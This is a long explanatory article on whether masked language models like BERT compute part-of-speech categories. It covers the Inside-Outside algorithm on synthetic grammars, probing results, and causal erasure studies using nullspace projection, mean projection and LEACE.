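Nobody knows the true probability of each word that could fill a gap in an English sentence, so nobody can say exactly what the best predictor would compute. Several research groups therefore trained masked models on artificial text generated from a known grammar. In such text, the context of a gap helps predict the hidden word only by indicating its category, and an exact algorithm for predicting the word first computes the probability of each category. Trained networks come close to the best possible predictions, and probes find much grammatical structure in their vectors. It is much harder to establish whether the networks use categories as the algorithm does.

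### A grammar with five rules

A context-free grammar generates a sentence by starting from one symbol, S, and replacing symbols until only words are left. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each replacement has a probability. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Rule | Probability | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| S → NNP VP | 1 | Sarah + saw a book |
| VP → VBD NP | 0.8 | saw + a book |
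| VP → VBD SC | 0.2 | saw + him sing |
| NP → DT NN | 1 | a + book |
| SC → PRP VB | 1 | him + sing |

The remaining symbols each produce a single word:

| Symbol | Words and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| NNP (proper noun) | Sarah 0.5, John 0.5 |
| VBD (past-tense verb) | saw 0.5, heard 0.5 |
| DT (determiner, here including possessives) | a 0.6, the 0.3, her 0.1 |
| PRP (personal pronoun) | him 0.6, her 0.4 |
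| NN (singular noun) | book 0.9, duck 0.1 |
| VB (base-form verb) | sing 0.8, duck 0.2 |

The symbols in the second table are the grammar's pre-terminals, which are parts of speech. The grammar is context-free because the replacement for a symbol never depends on its neighbours. For example, if the third word of a sentence is a determiner, the probability that it is "her" is 0.1, whatever the other words are.

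"Sarah saw her duck" has two derivations. In one, Sarah saw a bird, and in the other she saw a woman lower her head. Multiplying the probabilities of all the replacements in each derivation gives 0.002 for the first and 0.004 for the second. The grammar generates the sentence with a probability of 0.006, the sum of the two.

### Inside and outside probabilities

A long sentence can have too many derivations to list. The Inside-Outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, avoids listing them by computing two probabilities for each pairing of a symbol with a stretch of words.

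The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A produces exactly the words from position i to position j. For a single word, it is the probability in the second table. For a longer stretch, the algorithm tries every rule and every place to divide the words:

α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j), summed over B, C and k = i, …, j−1

In "saw her duck", for instance, "her duck" has an inside probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 as a noun phrase and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 as a small clause (SC). The inside probability of the whole verb phrase is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.012.

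The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability that the grammar generates all the *other* words, with A standing in for the words from i to j. It equals 1 for S over the whole sentence. From there the algorithm works down to shorter stretches:

β(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[B → C A] · α(C, k, i−1) · β(B, k, j) + Σ Pr[B → A C] · α(C, j+1, k) · β(B, i, k)

The first sum covers the cases where A is the right half of a larger phrase B, and the second covers those where A is the left half. Both run over all B, C and k. Multiplying α by β gives the probability of the whole sentence with A in that place.

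### Filling a gap

Now hide the third word, so that the sentence reads "Sarah saw [MASK] duck". The outside probabilities at the gap don't involve the hidden word, so the algorithm can still compute them:

- The verb phrase covers words 2 to 4, and its outside probability is 0.5, the probability of "Sarah".
- For words 3 and 4, the outside probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 for a noun phrase and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a small clause.
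- For the gap alone, it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for a determiner and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for a pronoun.

A determiner therefore has a probability of 2/3 and a pronoun 1/3. Before taking "duck" into account, these were 0.8 and 0.2. The pronoun gains because "duck" makes up a larger share of the verbs than of the nouns. Multiplying by the word probabilities gives the predictions:

| Word | As a determiner | As a pronoun | Total |
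|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| the | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| her | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| him | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The general formula is

P(w | context) = Σ Pr[A → w] · β(A, i, i) / Σ β(B, i, i)

where the first sum runs over the pre-terminals A, and the second, in the denominator, over all pre-terminals B. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, used it to prove that the Inside-Outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text from such a grammar.

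The proof relies on the mixture over categories, which is exact for such text. By definition, β(A, i, i) is the joint probability of A at the gap and all the other words, so dividing it by its sum over all pre-terminals gives the probability of A in that context. The formula therefore gives the true probability of every word, and no other predictions have a lower average cross-entropy.

The same method works for several gaps. Zhao and colleagues treat [MASK] as an extra word that every pre-terminal produces 15% of the time, and scale down the probabilities of the other words so that the total is still one. The modified grammar then generates sentences with gaps already in them.

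### Fitting the algorithm into a Transformer

Zhao and colleagues also showed how to build a Transformer that runs the algorithm. The first layer computes the inside probabilities of all two-word stretches, the second layer computes those of three-word stretches, and so on up to the whole sentence. The following layers compute outside probabilities, from the longest stretch down to single words. Each attention head handles one symbol of the grammar. The inside formula multiplies numbers from one position by numbers from another and adds up the results, which attention already does. However, the construction replaces the usual softmax with a simpler function.

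The resulting network is enormous. For a grammar learned from the Penn Treebank, with about 1,600 symbols and sentences of 25 words, the sizes compare as follows:

| | Heads per layer | Numbers per vector | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 1,600 | 80,000 | about 50 |
| Approximate algorithm | 15 | 1,275 | 51 |
| BERT (smaller version) | 12 | 768 | 12 |

The approximation relies on two savings. A few symbols account for most phrases in English, so Zhao and colleagues kept only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and, for the outside probabilities, the 45 most frequent pre-terminals. The probabilities of the 20 phrase symbols are also correlated, so 15 weighted combinations preserve most of the information. (The full grammar has 720 pre-terminals because the learning method splits each part of speech into finer types. The categories that the best predictor needs are therefore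 finer than those of the Treebank.)

To see how much the savings cost, they measured how well each version recovered the phrases in Treebank sentences, as an F1 score, and how uncertain its predictions were for one hidden word in generated sentences:

| Version | Corpus F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 75.90 | 50.80 |
| 20 phrase symbols | 68.41 | 55.16 |
| 20 phrase symbols in 15 combinations | 68.20 | 55.52 |
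| 20 phrase symbols in 10 combinations | 61.72 | 57.05 |
| 10 phrase symbols | 57.14 | 59.57 |

For comparison, a trivial method that always branches to the right scores below 40 F1. The version with 15 heads increases prediction loss by about 0.13 bits per hidden word. Keeping just 10 phrase symbols increases it by only 0.23 bits but lowers F1 by almost 19 points. A rough parse is evidently enough to predict words nearly as well as possible, so training does little to make a network parse precisely.

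The savings don't reduce the number of layers, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to bring that number close to BERT's. The order of computation also differs from BERT's. In the exact construction, the category probabilities at a gap appear only in the last layer, whereas in BERT the categories of hidden words become more separable throughout the network.

### Probing the trained networks

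A Transformer can run the algorithm, but training doesn't necessarily produce one that does. To investigate this, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on 10 million generated sentences. Generated text also prevents a probe for grammar from relying on meaning, as it may with natural sentences. Maudslay and Cotterell found in 2021 that such probes do much worse on grammatical but meaningless sentences.

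One probe predicted how the depth of the tree changes from word to word, and the researchers rebuilt the tree from its answers. Another predicted, from the vectors at the two ends of a stretch of words, the probability that the Inside-Outside algorithm gives to that stretch being a phrase. The table shows linear probes for trees on generated sentences, and probes with one hidden layer for phrase probabilities on Treebank sentences:

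| Layers | Heads | Sentence F1 for trees | Correlation, 2-word stretches | Correlation, 10-word stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 63.16 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12 | 69.96 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 12 | 71.23 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 12 | 71.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 3 | 64.71 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 24 | 70.76 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The exact algorithm reaches an F1 of 81.61 on the same trees. The probes' scores levelled off at about the third or fourth layer, far sooner than they could if the network handled one phrase length per layer. Linear probes trained on generated sentences and tested on real ones still reached 64.26 with the 12-layer, 12-head network, so they had found structure common to both.

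Much of the tree score comes from short phrases that can be identified from neighbouring words. A probe with one hidden layer scored 62.67 when given only the starting vectors of three adjacent words, which contain no wider context. The same kind of probe scored 73.71 with the best layer of the 12-layer, 12-head network, though the choice of input vectors also differed.

The evidence for long phrases is weaker still. For ten-word stretches, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the true phrase probabilities. The correlation was higher, at 0.58, when the researchers replaced those probabilities with random numbers, one for each pair of end words. The probe with a hidden layer did better on the true values, but only by a small margin (0.77 against 0.68). For two-word stretches, even the linear probe did clearly better on the true values (0.88 against 0.62).

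None of these probes tested for the probability of each part of speech at a masked position, which is the quantity that matters most here. Zhao and colleagues also found that the average distance attention reaches grew with depth, as in their construction, but heads within one layer reached very different distances, which the construction doesn't explain. They acknowledge that the trained networks may use a quite different mechanism whose vectors happen to contain the phrase probabilities.

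### How close the predictions come to the optimum

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, derived the same formula independently and used it to measure how far trained networks are from the best possible predictions. They learned a grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. It had 2.5 million rules, and the learning procedure had split the original 96 symbols into 718. They then generated 7.5 million sentences and trained small networks with 8 layers and 256 numbers per vector:

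| Network | Training task | Perplexity | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked words | 71.9 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | Masked words | 71.8 | 63.9 |
| DeBERTa | Masked words | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | Next word | 192.8 | 183.1 |

DeBERTa, a variant of BERT that represents the distances between words separately, was about 0.15 bits per word short of the optimum. Its log probabilities explained 93% of the variation in the true ones. GPT-2 came closer to its optimum, although predicting the next word is more uncertain than predicting a masked one. GPT-2's optimum comes from a sample of only 1,100 words because the calculation was slow. DeBERTa improved with more layers, so part of the gap is probably due to the networks being small.

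Jumelet and Zuidema compared DeBERTa's probabilities with the true ones throughout training to see which parts of speech it learned first. Its probabilities for punctuation and pronouns were close to the true ones almost from the start. They suggest that punctuation depends more on position than on context, since most sentences end with a full stop. Both classes also have few members, so a network can get fairly close just by learning how common each member is.

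Jumelet and Zuidema also trained a probe to read parts of speech from DeBERTa's vectors. They tested it on words that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising each word's tag. Accuracy levelled off at about 90% after 40% of DeBERTa's training. The probe could read parts of speech from around the third layer to the top, whereas in BERT accuracy declines towards the top layers. They attribute this difference to the artificial text, which offers little to learn besides syntax.

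The probe did worse on words where DeBERTa's predictions were further from the truth (a correlation of −0.51). The researchers conclude that representing parts of speech is "a prerequisite for competent language model performance". But the correlation could also arise if some words, such as rare ones, are hard for both the probe and DeBERTa.

### Why good predictions already reveal the category

If a network perfectly predicts words in text from such a grammar, we can calculate the category probabilities from its predictions, however it works. In the small grammar above, "him" is always a pronoun and makes up 60% of pronouns. If the network correctly gives "him" a probability of 0.2 at a gap, the probability of a pronoun there is 0.2 / 0.6, or 1/3. A lookup table with the correct word probabilities for every context would give the same result, even though it contains no categories.

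The same reasoning works for larger grammars as long as no pre-terminal's word probabilities are a mixture of other pre-terminals' word probabilities. The optimality proof explains why category information should be present at a masked position in the last layer, but it applies equally whether the network works out the category as a step towards predicting the word or the category is a by-product of the word predictions.

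Stronger evidence has to come from things that the correct word probabilities don't determine, such as information about phrases higher in the parse tree, or the network's behaviour on text that violates the training grammar.

### Stricter tests on simple trees

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on a simpler artificial language in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. Each sequence consisted of the 16 symbols at the bottom of a tree with a fixed shape and four levels of branching. The language had only four symbols, and no pair of neighbours could be produced by two different parent symbols (unlike "her duck"). The researchers trained a four-layer encoder to fill in one hidden symbol at a time and compared it with belief propagation, the form that the Inside-Outside algorithm takes on a fixed tree.

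The network's probabilities closely matched the exact ones, and still matched fairly well on sequences of random symbols, which look nothing like the training data. Another test used sequences generated without some of the long-range dependencies. An algorithm that wrongly assumes those dependencies is no longer optimal on these sequences, and the network was exactly as accurate as that algorithm. A network that had only memorised common patterns would probably not lose accuracy in the same way.

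The network learned short-range dependencies before longer ones. Similarly, probes could read a symbol's nearest ancestors in the tree from early layers but needed later layers for more distant ones. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also describes this kind of computation as emerging in stages.

These results also reduce the problem of depth. For sequences of 16 symbols, the construction by Zhao and colleagues would need about 32 layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues proved that four are enough if the vectors store more intermediate results, but they don't claim that the trained network uses this solution. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed this year that on fixed trees the upward pass is enough, with the downward pass reduced to a single final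 layer, and that trained Transformers can find this solution. But English sentences don't have trees of a fixed shape, so a network trained on them also has to work out the shape.

With more complicated grammars, masked models seem to take shortcuts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated sequences of typically about 250 symbols from grammars with seven levels. They trained 12-layer networks and used linear probes to read the grammar symbols above each position. These are the accuracies for the hardest grammar:

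| Level of the grammar | DeBERTa, masked words | GPT with relative positions | Untrained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the words | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Second | 99.6 | 97.5 | 49.9 |
| Third | 96.3 | 94.8 | 44.6 |
| Fourth | 84.0 | 92.9 | 59.1 |
| Fifth, near the root | 77.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked model can infer a missing symbol by matching patterns in about 20 neighbours, so it has little need for the upper levels of the grammar tree. Such a model could still know parts of speech well, because they are at the bottom of the tree. But this counts against the idea that training on masked words generally produces a full Inside-Outside computation. Models trained on English should be even more likely to use shortcuts, because English grammar is less locally ambiguous than theirs. They found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar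 derived from the Penn Treebank to good accuracy.

Another experiment trained GPT on text from a grammar whose lowest symbols stood for overlapping groups of words, much like parts of speech. After training, the starting vectors of words from the same group clustered together. This shows that next-word prediction can produce such clusters, but leaves open whether masked prediction does too.

*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) proves limits on the error in a Transformer's masked predictions on tree-structured data, even when the Transformer doesn't know the trees in advance. The proof assumes that training finds the best fit to the data. It also covers only the predictions, so a network could stay within these limits without computing anything like outside probabilities.

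### Grammatical text without meaning

Jumelet and Zuidema found that word frequencies in sentences generated from their learned grammar followed almost the same curve as in the original books. Short word sequences were also more natural than those from a simpler grammar without split symbols. But the sentences make little sense, for example "The Captain arrived and went apt of some not to think."

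The grammar captures only part of what determines which words occur together. A simple grammar may encode that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats. Splitting the symbols helps a little, because some of the finer categories can reflect such preferences. Even so, a DeBERTa trained on the original sentences reached a perplexity of 41.1, while the one trained on far more generated sentences reached 71.1. Much of that difference, about 0.8 bits per hidden word, presumably comes from relations between words that the grammar doesn't capture.

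A network trained on English, such as BERT, can learn that "bark" often occurs with "dog", and may get some of the same evidence without first identifying a verb. Experiments on generated text therefore probably overstate how much such a network depends on parts of speech.

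## What happens to word prediction when category information is removed

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors tests more directly whether the model depends on it to predict masked words. When Elazar and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing*, prediction accuracy fell from 57% to 33%, but their method also removed a lot of unrelated information. With more precise methods, accuracy falls by about 7 or 8 points, which is still far more than when random directions are removed.

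### Erasing a property in rounds

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced as a way to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Delete from every vector whatever lies along the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.

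For a single direction w, the second step replaces each vector h with

h − (w · h / w · w) w

The classifier's score depends on h only through w · h, which is now zero for every vector, so this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. A new one often can. Take the earlier example of two determiners at (1, 3) and (2, 4) and two nouns at (3, 1) and (4, 2), and suppose the classifier looks only at the first coordinate, which is below 2.5 for the determiners and above it for the nouns. Deleting that coordinate leaves 3 and 4 for the determiners and 1 and 2 for the nouns, so a second classifier can still separate them perfectly. After the second round nothing remains of the vectors at all. (The classifiers in the study look for the widest gap between the classes, so they would choose a better direction in this tiny example. With real vectors they still need many rounds.)

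The researchers hid one word at a time, took BERT's last-layer vector at the masked position, erased a property from it, and passed the result to the output layer. They counted how often the top prediction was the hidden word. The properties included 12 broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, 45 finer ones, and the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. Erasing the broad parts of speech took 20 rounds, each removing 12 directions, for a total of 240 directions from a 768-dimensional vector.

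### Two controls

Almost any change to a vector can make predictions worse, so the first control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If predictions worsen as much as when the property is removed, the experiment gives no evidence that the property matters.

The second control tests whether the damage comes from removing information that is only correlated with the property. A word's position in the sentence, for instance, is correlated with its grammatical role, so the classifiers may pick up both. The researchers restored the correct label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each vector, with a different set for each label, and trained the output layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

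These are the results at masked positions, in percent:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal | With correct labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
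| Named entity | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

The first row doesn't show whether word prediction depends on grammatical relations. Removing them took 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, so evidently neither this removal nor the random control left anything to predict from. But removing broad parts of speech or named entities harmed prediction much more than the random control did.

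Removing information about phrase boundaries barely affected BERT's word prediction, even though a probe could identify the boundaries with about 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. For named entities, the probe beat always guessing the most common answer by less than five points, but removing the information lowered word-prediction accuracy by nine points. How well a probe can identify a property is therefore a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depend on it. These numbers don't show which properties matter most, though, because the method removed 240 directions for broad parts of speech and only 35 for phrase starts.

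At masked positions, restoring the correct broad part of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57%. The label gives BERT new information about the hidden word. In "Sarah bought [MASK] a book", for example, the context allows "John", but a pronoun label rules it out. This added information can make up for other things the erasure destroyed, so recovery is more convincing for visible words, where BERT already had the word. Removing the broad parts of speech lowered accuracy on visible words from 94.1% to 61.9%, and restoring the labels raised it to 97.3%.

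### Function words lose the most

The average hides large differences between classes. When Elazar and colleagues removed all the broad parts of speech at once, accuracy changed as follows:

| Class of the hidden word | Before | After random removal | After removing part of speech | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 | 73.7 |
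| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 | 65.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 | 37.1 |
| Adposition | 73.8 | 72.2 | 37.9 | 35.9 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 | 11.7 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 | 8.7 |

Removing random directions instead of category information caused nearly half as large a drop in BERT's accuracy on nouns. When category information was removed, BERT lost most of its accuracy on closed classes such as conjunctions and determiners, often because it predicted a word from an open class. In three sentences, it predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". For 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, a tagger classed 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 afterwards.

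This is roughly what one would expect from splitting the uncertainty about a word into uncertainty about its category and uncertainty about which word in that category it is. There are only a few determiners, so knowing that one is missing provides most of the information needed to predict it. But knowing that a noun is missing still leaves thousands of candidates, and the evidence that favours "dog" over "book" mostly survives the erasure.

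But the same fact makes the result for closed classes hard to interpret. "The" accounts for a large share of all determiners, so the direction that separates determiners from other words must also carry much of the evidence that the masked word is "the". Removing that direction could therefore cause the same loss of accuracy even if BERT never computed the category.

The researchers also removed one distinction at a time, such as noun versus everything else, using 60 rounds for each. Removing the distinction between determiners and other words lowered overall accuracy by 5.9 points. Removing the one for nouns lowered it by only 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for random removal. Hernandez and Andreas had seen something similar. After they deleted the few dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun, BERT still put nouns in noun slots.

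A further test, in the paper's appendix, used Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which group words arbitrarily. Erasing these tags harmed word prediction more than erasing random directions did, but less than erasing parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues consider this a poor control because the erased directions help to distinguish individual words, which the model must do to predict them. It is arguably the more useful comparison for testing whether categories are a by-product of word prediction, since it shows that a grammatical grouping of words matters more than an arbitrary one. In the last layer, however, one would expect this result under either account.

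### Removing the category from earlier layers

To find out where the information matters, the researchers erased a property from one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and compared the damage with that caused by erasing random directions. Erasing broad parts of speech at masked positions did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Erasing named entities did the most harm at layer 4, and erasing phrase boundaries did the most between layers 5 and 7. Yet probes could identify parts of speech accurately only in the upper layers.

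BERT also failed to rebuild part-of-speech information after the researchers erased it at layer 2. Probes on the later layers were between 32.7% and 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common class.

Of the three accounts of why BERT's vectors reflect categories, the one in which the category is an intermediate step best fits the peak at layer 3. If category information only summarized BERT's guesses about the word, we would expect it to matter little before those guesses had formed. The evidence isn't decisive, however, because the experiment didn't separate the edit's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers, and it removed different numbers of directions at different layers.

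The results were very different when the words were visible. Parts of speech mattered most at layer 11, where erasing them lowered the word-prediction score by 41 points more than the control did. In some layers, erasing them even improved prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the ordering by Tenney and colleagues, which puts parts of speech first. Elazar and colleagues argue that their method shows which layers are responsible for a property, while probes show only where it is easy to extract.

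### Why the original method removes too much

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why iterative nullspace projection needs so many rounds. Each round deletes the direction a classifier uses to separate two classes, and that direction depends mainly on the vectors closest to the boundary between them. After the deletion, most of one class may still lie apart from most of the other, so another classifier can separate them. On word vectors labelled by gender, the method needed 10 to 15 rounds. The researchers reproduced its overall effect by removing one well-chosen direction and then several random ones, so much of what the later rounds do is no more targeted than removing random directions.

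Their alternative, mean projection, deletes the direction between the averages of the two classes. In the example above, the determiners average (1.5, 3.5) and the nouns (3.5, 1.5), so the direction is (2, −2). Deleting it moves the determiners to (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the nouns to the same two points. No classifier can now tell the classes apart, but the two words within each class still differ. With more than two classes, the version used on BERT deletes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other vectors to the average of that class.

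There is a mathematical reason to focus on averages. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average vector. If the averages are equal, any linear score also has the same average in every class, and the usual measures of loss then reward nothing beyond the constant guess. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by the mean squared distance that the vectors move:

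LEACE(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − m)

Here m is the average of all vectors, W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the category, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the part of the vector that is correlated with the category. With 18 broad parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech slightly better than guessing.

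Belrose and colleagues used both methods to repeat the layer experiment on visible words. The older method did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues, who had subtracted the damage caused by removing random directions, also found a peak at layer 11 for visible words. Their control may have corrected for much of the unrelated damage, which gives some support to the peak at layer 3 for masked words, though neither team tested that peak with LEACE.

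### How much of the loss remains

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiments with the original method, mean projection and LEACE. For visible words, removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% with mean projection and to 90.2% with LEACE, losses of about 7 and 4 points. The loss first reported for the original method was 32 points, and their rerun of it gave 21. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

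At masked positions, where accuracy starts at 57.0%, they found:

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 17.0 | 13.9 | 33.3 |
| Random directions, same number | 9.2 | 4.7 | 54.3 |
| Mean projection | 44.6 | 34.2 | 48.6 |
| Random directions, same number | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| LEACE | 48.2 | 37.6 | 50.4 |
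| Random directions, same number | 56.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

The rerun of the old method almost exactly matched the original result for broad parts of speech, at 33.3%. The newer methods eliminated between 65% and 72% of that loss. After any of the three methods, a probe for the broad parts of speech did worse than always guessing the most common class, so the newer methods' advantage doesn't seem to come from leaving the category readable.

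The newer methods give stronger evidence that BERT depends on fine part-of-speech information. In the rerun of the old method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones, the reverse of the original finding, so the comparison did not show that BERT depends on this information. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 45 directions, yet accuracy fell by 19 to 23 points, compared with less than half a point in the random control.

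It makes sense that the fine categories matter more than the broad ones. Choosing between "author" and "authors", for example, depends on whether the noun is singular or plural, a distinction the 12 broad classes don't include. But finer categories also narrow down the word itself more, so part of the larger loss must come from removing evidence about the particular word. Random directions can't control for this because they carry little such evidence.

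After grammatical relations were removed, restoring the correct labels brought accuracy on visible words back to about 97% with mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% with the old method. At masked positions, it raised accuracy to between 62% and 67% with every method, above the original 57%. Even the badly damaged vectors passed this control, which confirms that it is too lenient when the word is hidden.

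Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also break the loss down by class, and function words again suffer most. Determiners lost 68 points with either of the newer methods. Conjunctions lost 80 with mean projection and 60 with LEACE, while verbs lost nothing. However, very few examples seem to lie behind these numbers. The percentages are what one would get from 34 determiners, five conjunctions and two pronouns in a sample of 334 words, in which case the 60 points for conjunctions are three words. (The breakdown appears among the results for visible words, but its starting accuracies average 57%, so it probably describes masked positions.)

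If this reconstruction is right, BERT predicted 34 fewer words correctly after mean projection and 27 fewer after LEACE, and determiners accounted for 23 of each drop. The remaining effect of removing broad parts of speech would then be mostly on determiners. The original study had far more examples and found the same contrast between function words and nouns, so the pattern is probably real, but its size with the newer methods is uncertain. All the results come from single runs, although the researchers report similar results where they repeated runs.

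### Changing a property instead of erasing it

When researchers erase a property, they can predict only that something will get worse. Changing the property is a stronger test, because they can predict which words should become more likely. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses this test on sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The masked verb should be "is", because its subject is "the skater". If BERT represented the masked position as inside the relative clause "the officers love", it should instead predict "are", to agree with "the officers".

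They found eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then edited the vector at the masked position so that it pointed to the "inside" end of all eight. For example, if the vector's component along one direction was −0.5, they flipped the sign and multiplied it by four, giving +2. They left the rest of the vector unchanged.

The edit raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. It had no significant effect when the nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Such a selective effect is unlikely to come from general damage to the vector, and edits along random directions did not produce it.

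Only edits in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8, had the expected effect, although probes could detect the property in every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to use a fairly general distinction between the inside and outside of a relative clause when it predicts a verb's form.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, traced how BERT passes a noun's number to a masked verb. They erased the distinction between singular and plural at either the noun or the verb. Erasing it at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb hurt agreement only after layer 9, by which point BERT had evidently passed the information on. Most of the information reached the verb through other words. Blocking attention from the verb to the noun lowered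 accuracy by about 10 points, whereas blocking attention from all words to the noun lowered it by up to 40.

This study used iterative nullspace projection with a better control than random directions alone. Removing the directions that encode number in verbs did no harm at nouns, nor did removing those for nouns at masked verbs. If the method caused general damage, these swaps would have done harm too. BERT thus encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, so how it represents even a property this simple depends on part of speech.

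Another approach changes the sentence instead of the vectors. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that changes the number or gender of a noun in a Spanish sentence and adjusts the words that agree with it. For example, changing the noun from masculine to feminine turns "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) into "la programadora talentosa". A native speaker judged 73 of 100 such sentences correct.

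They then masked the noun, a determiner or an adjective, and compared the predictions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, before and after the change. Number affected the predictions more than gender did. They also calculated the average shift that each change causes in the masked position's vector. Adding this fixed shift to the original vectors reduced the average difference between the two sets of predictions by more than half in every case, so it reproduced much of the effect of rewriting the sentence. A similar test for parts of speech would be harder to construct, because replacing a noun with a verb usually means changing the rest of the sentence.

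### Nonlinear traces and untested categories

All the erasure methods above remove only information that a linear classifier can use. They can miss category information in the other arrangement from the beginning, where determiners are at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and nouns are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes average (0.5, 0.5), so mean projection and LEACE would change nothing. The category information would remain intact, and BERT's later layers could use it because they are nonlinear.

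Such traces occur in practice. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier did no better than chance, but a nonlinear one was still right 82% of the time when they used mean projection and 85% when they used the older method. It is less clear how much these traces affect BERT's predictions. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied LEACE to networks trained on translation and semantic parsing, and concludes from the resulting damage that most of the syntactic information these networks use is linear. This may not hold for masked prediction.

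Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared ways of editing BERT's vectors at masked verbs. They trained separate probes to check whether an edit had changed the subject's grammatical number (completeness) and left another noun's number unchanged (selectivity). In the last layer, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used in the study of relative clauses, which flips a property, scored 1.00 and 0.72, although it used the same classifiers.

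The low score for erasure may exaggerate the problem. As Canby and colleagues acknowledge, every real noun is singular or plural, so a probe is never trained on a vector without number and may classify one confidently without good evidence. They also didn't test mean projection or LEACE.

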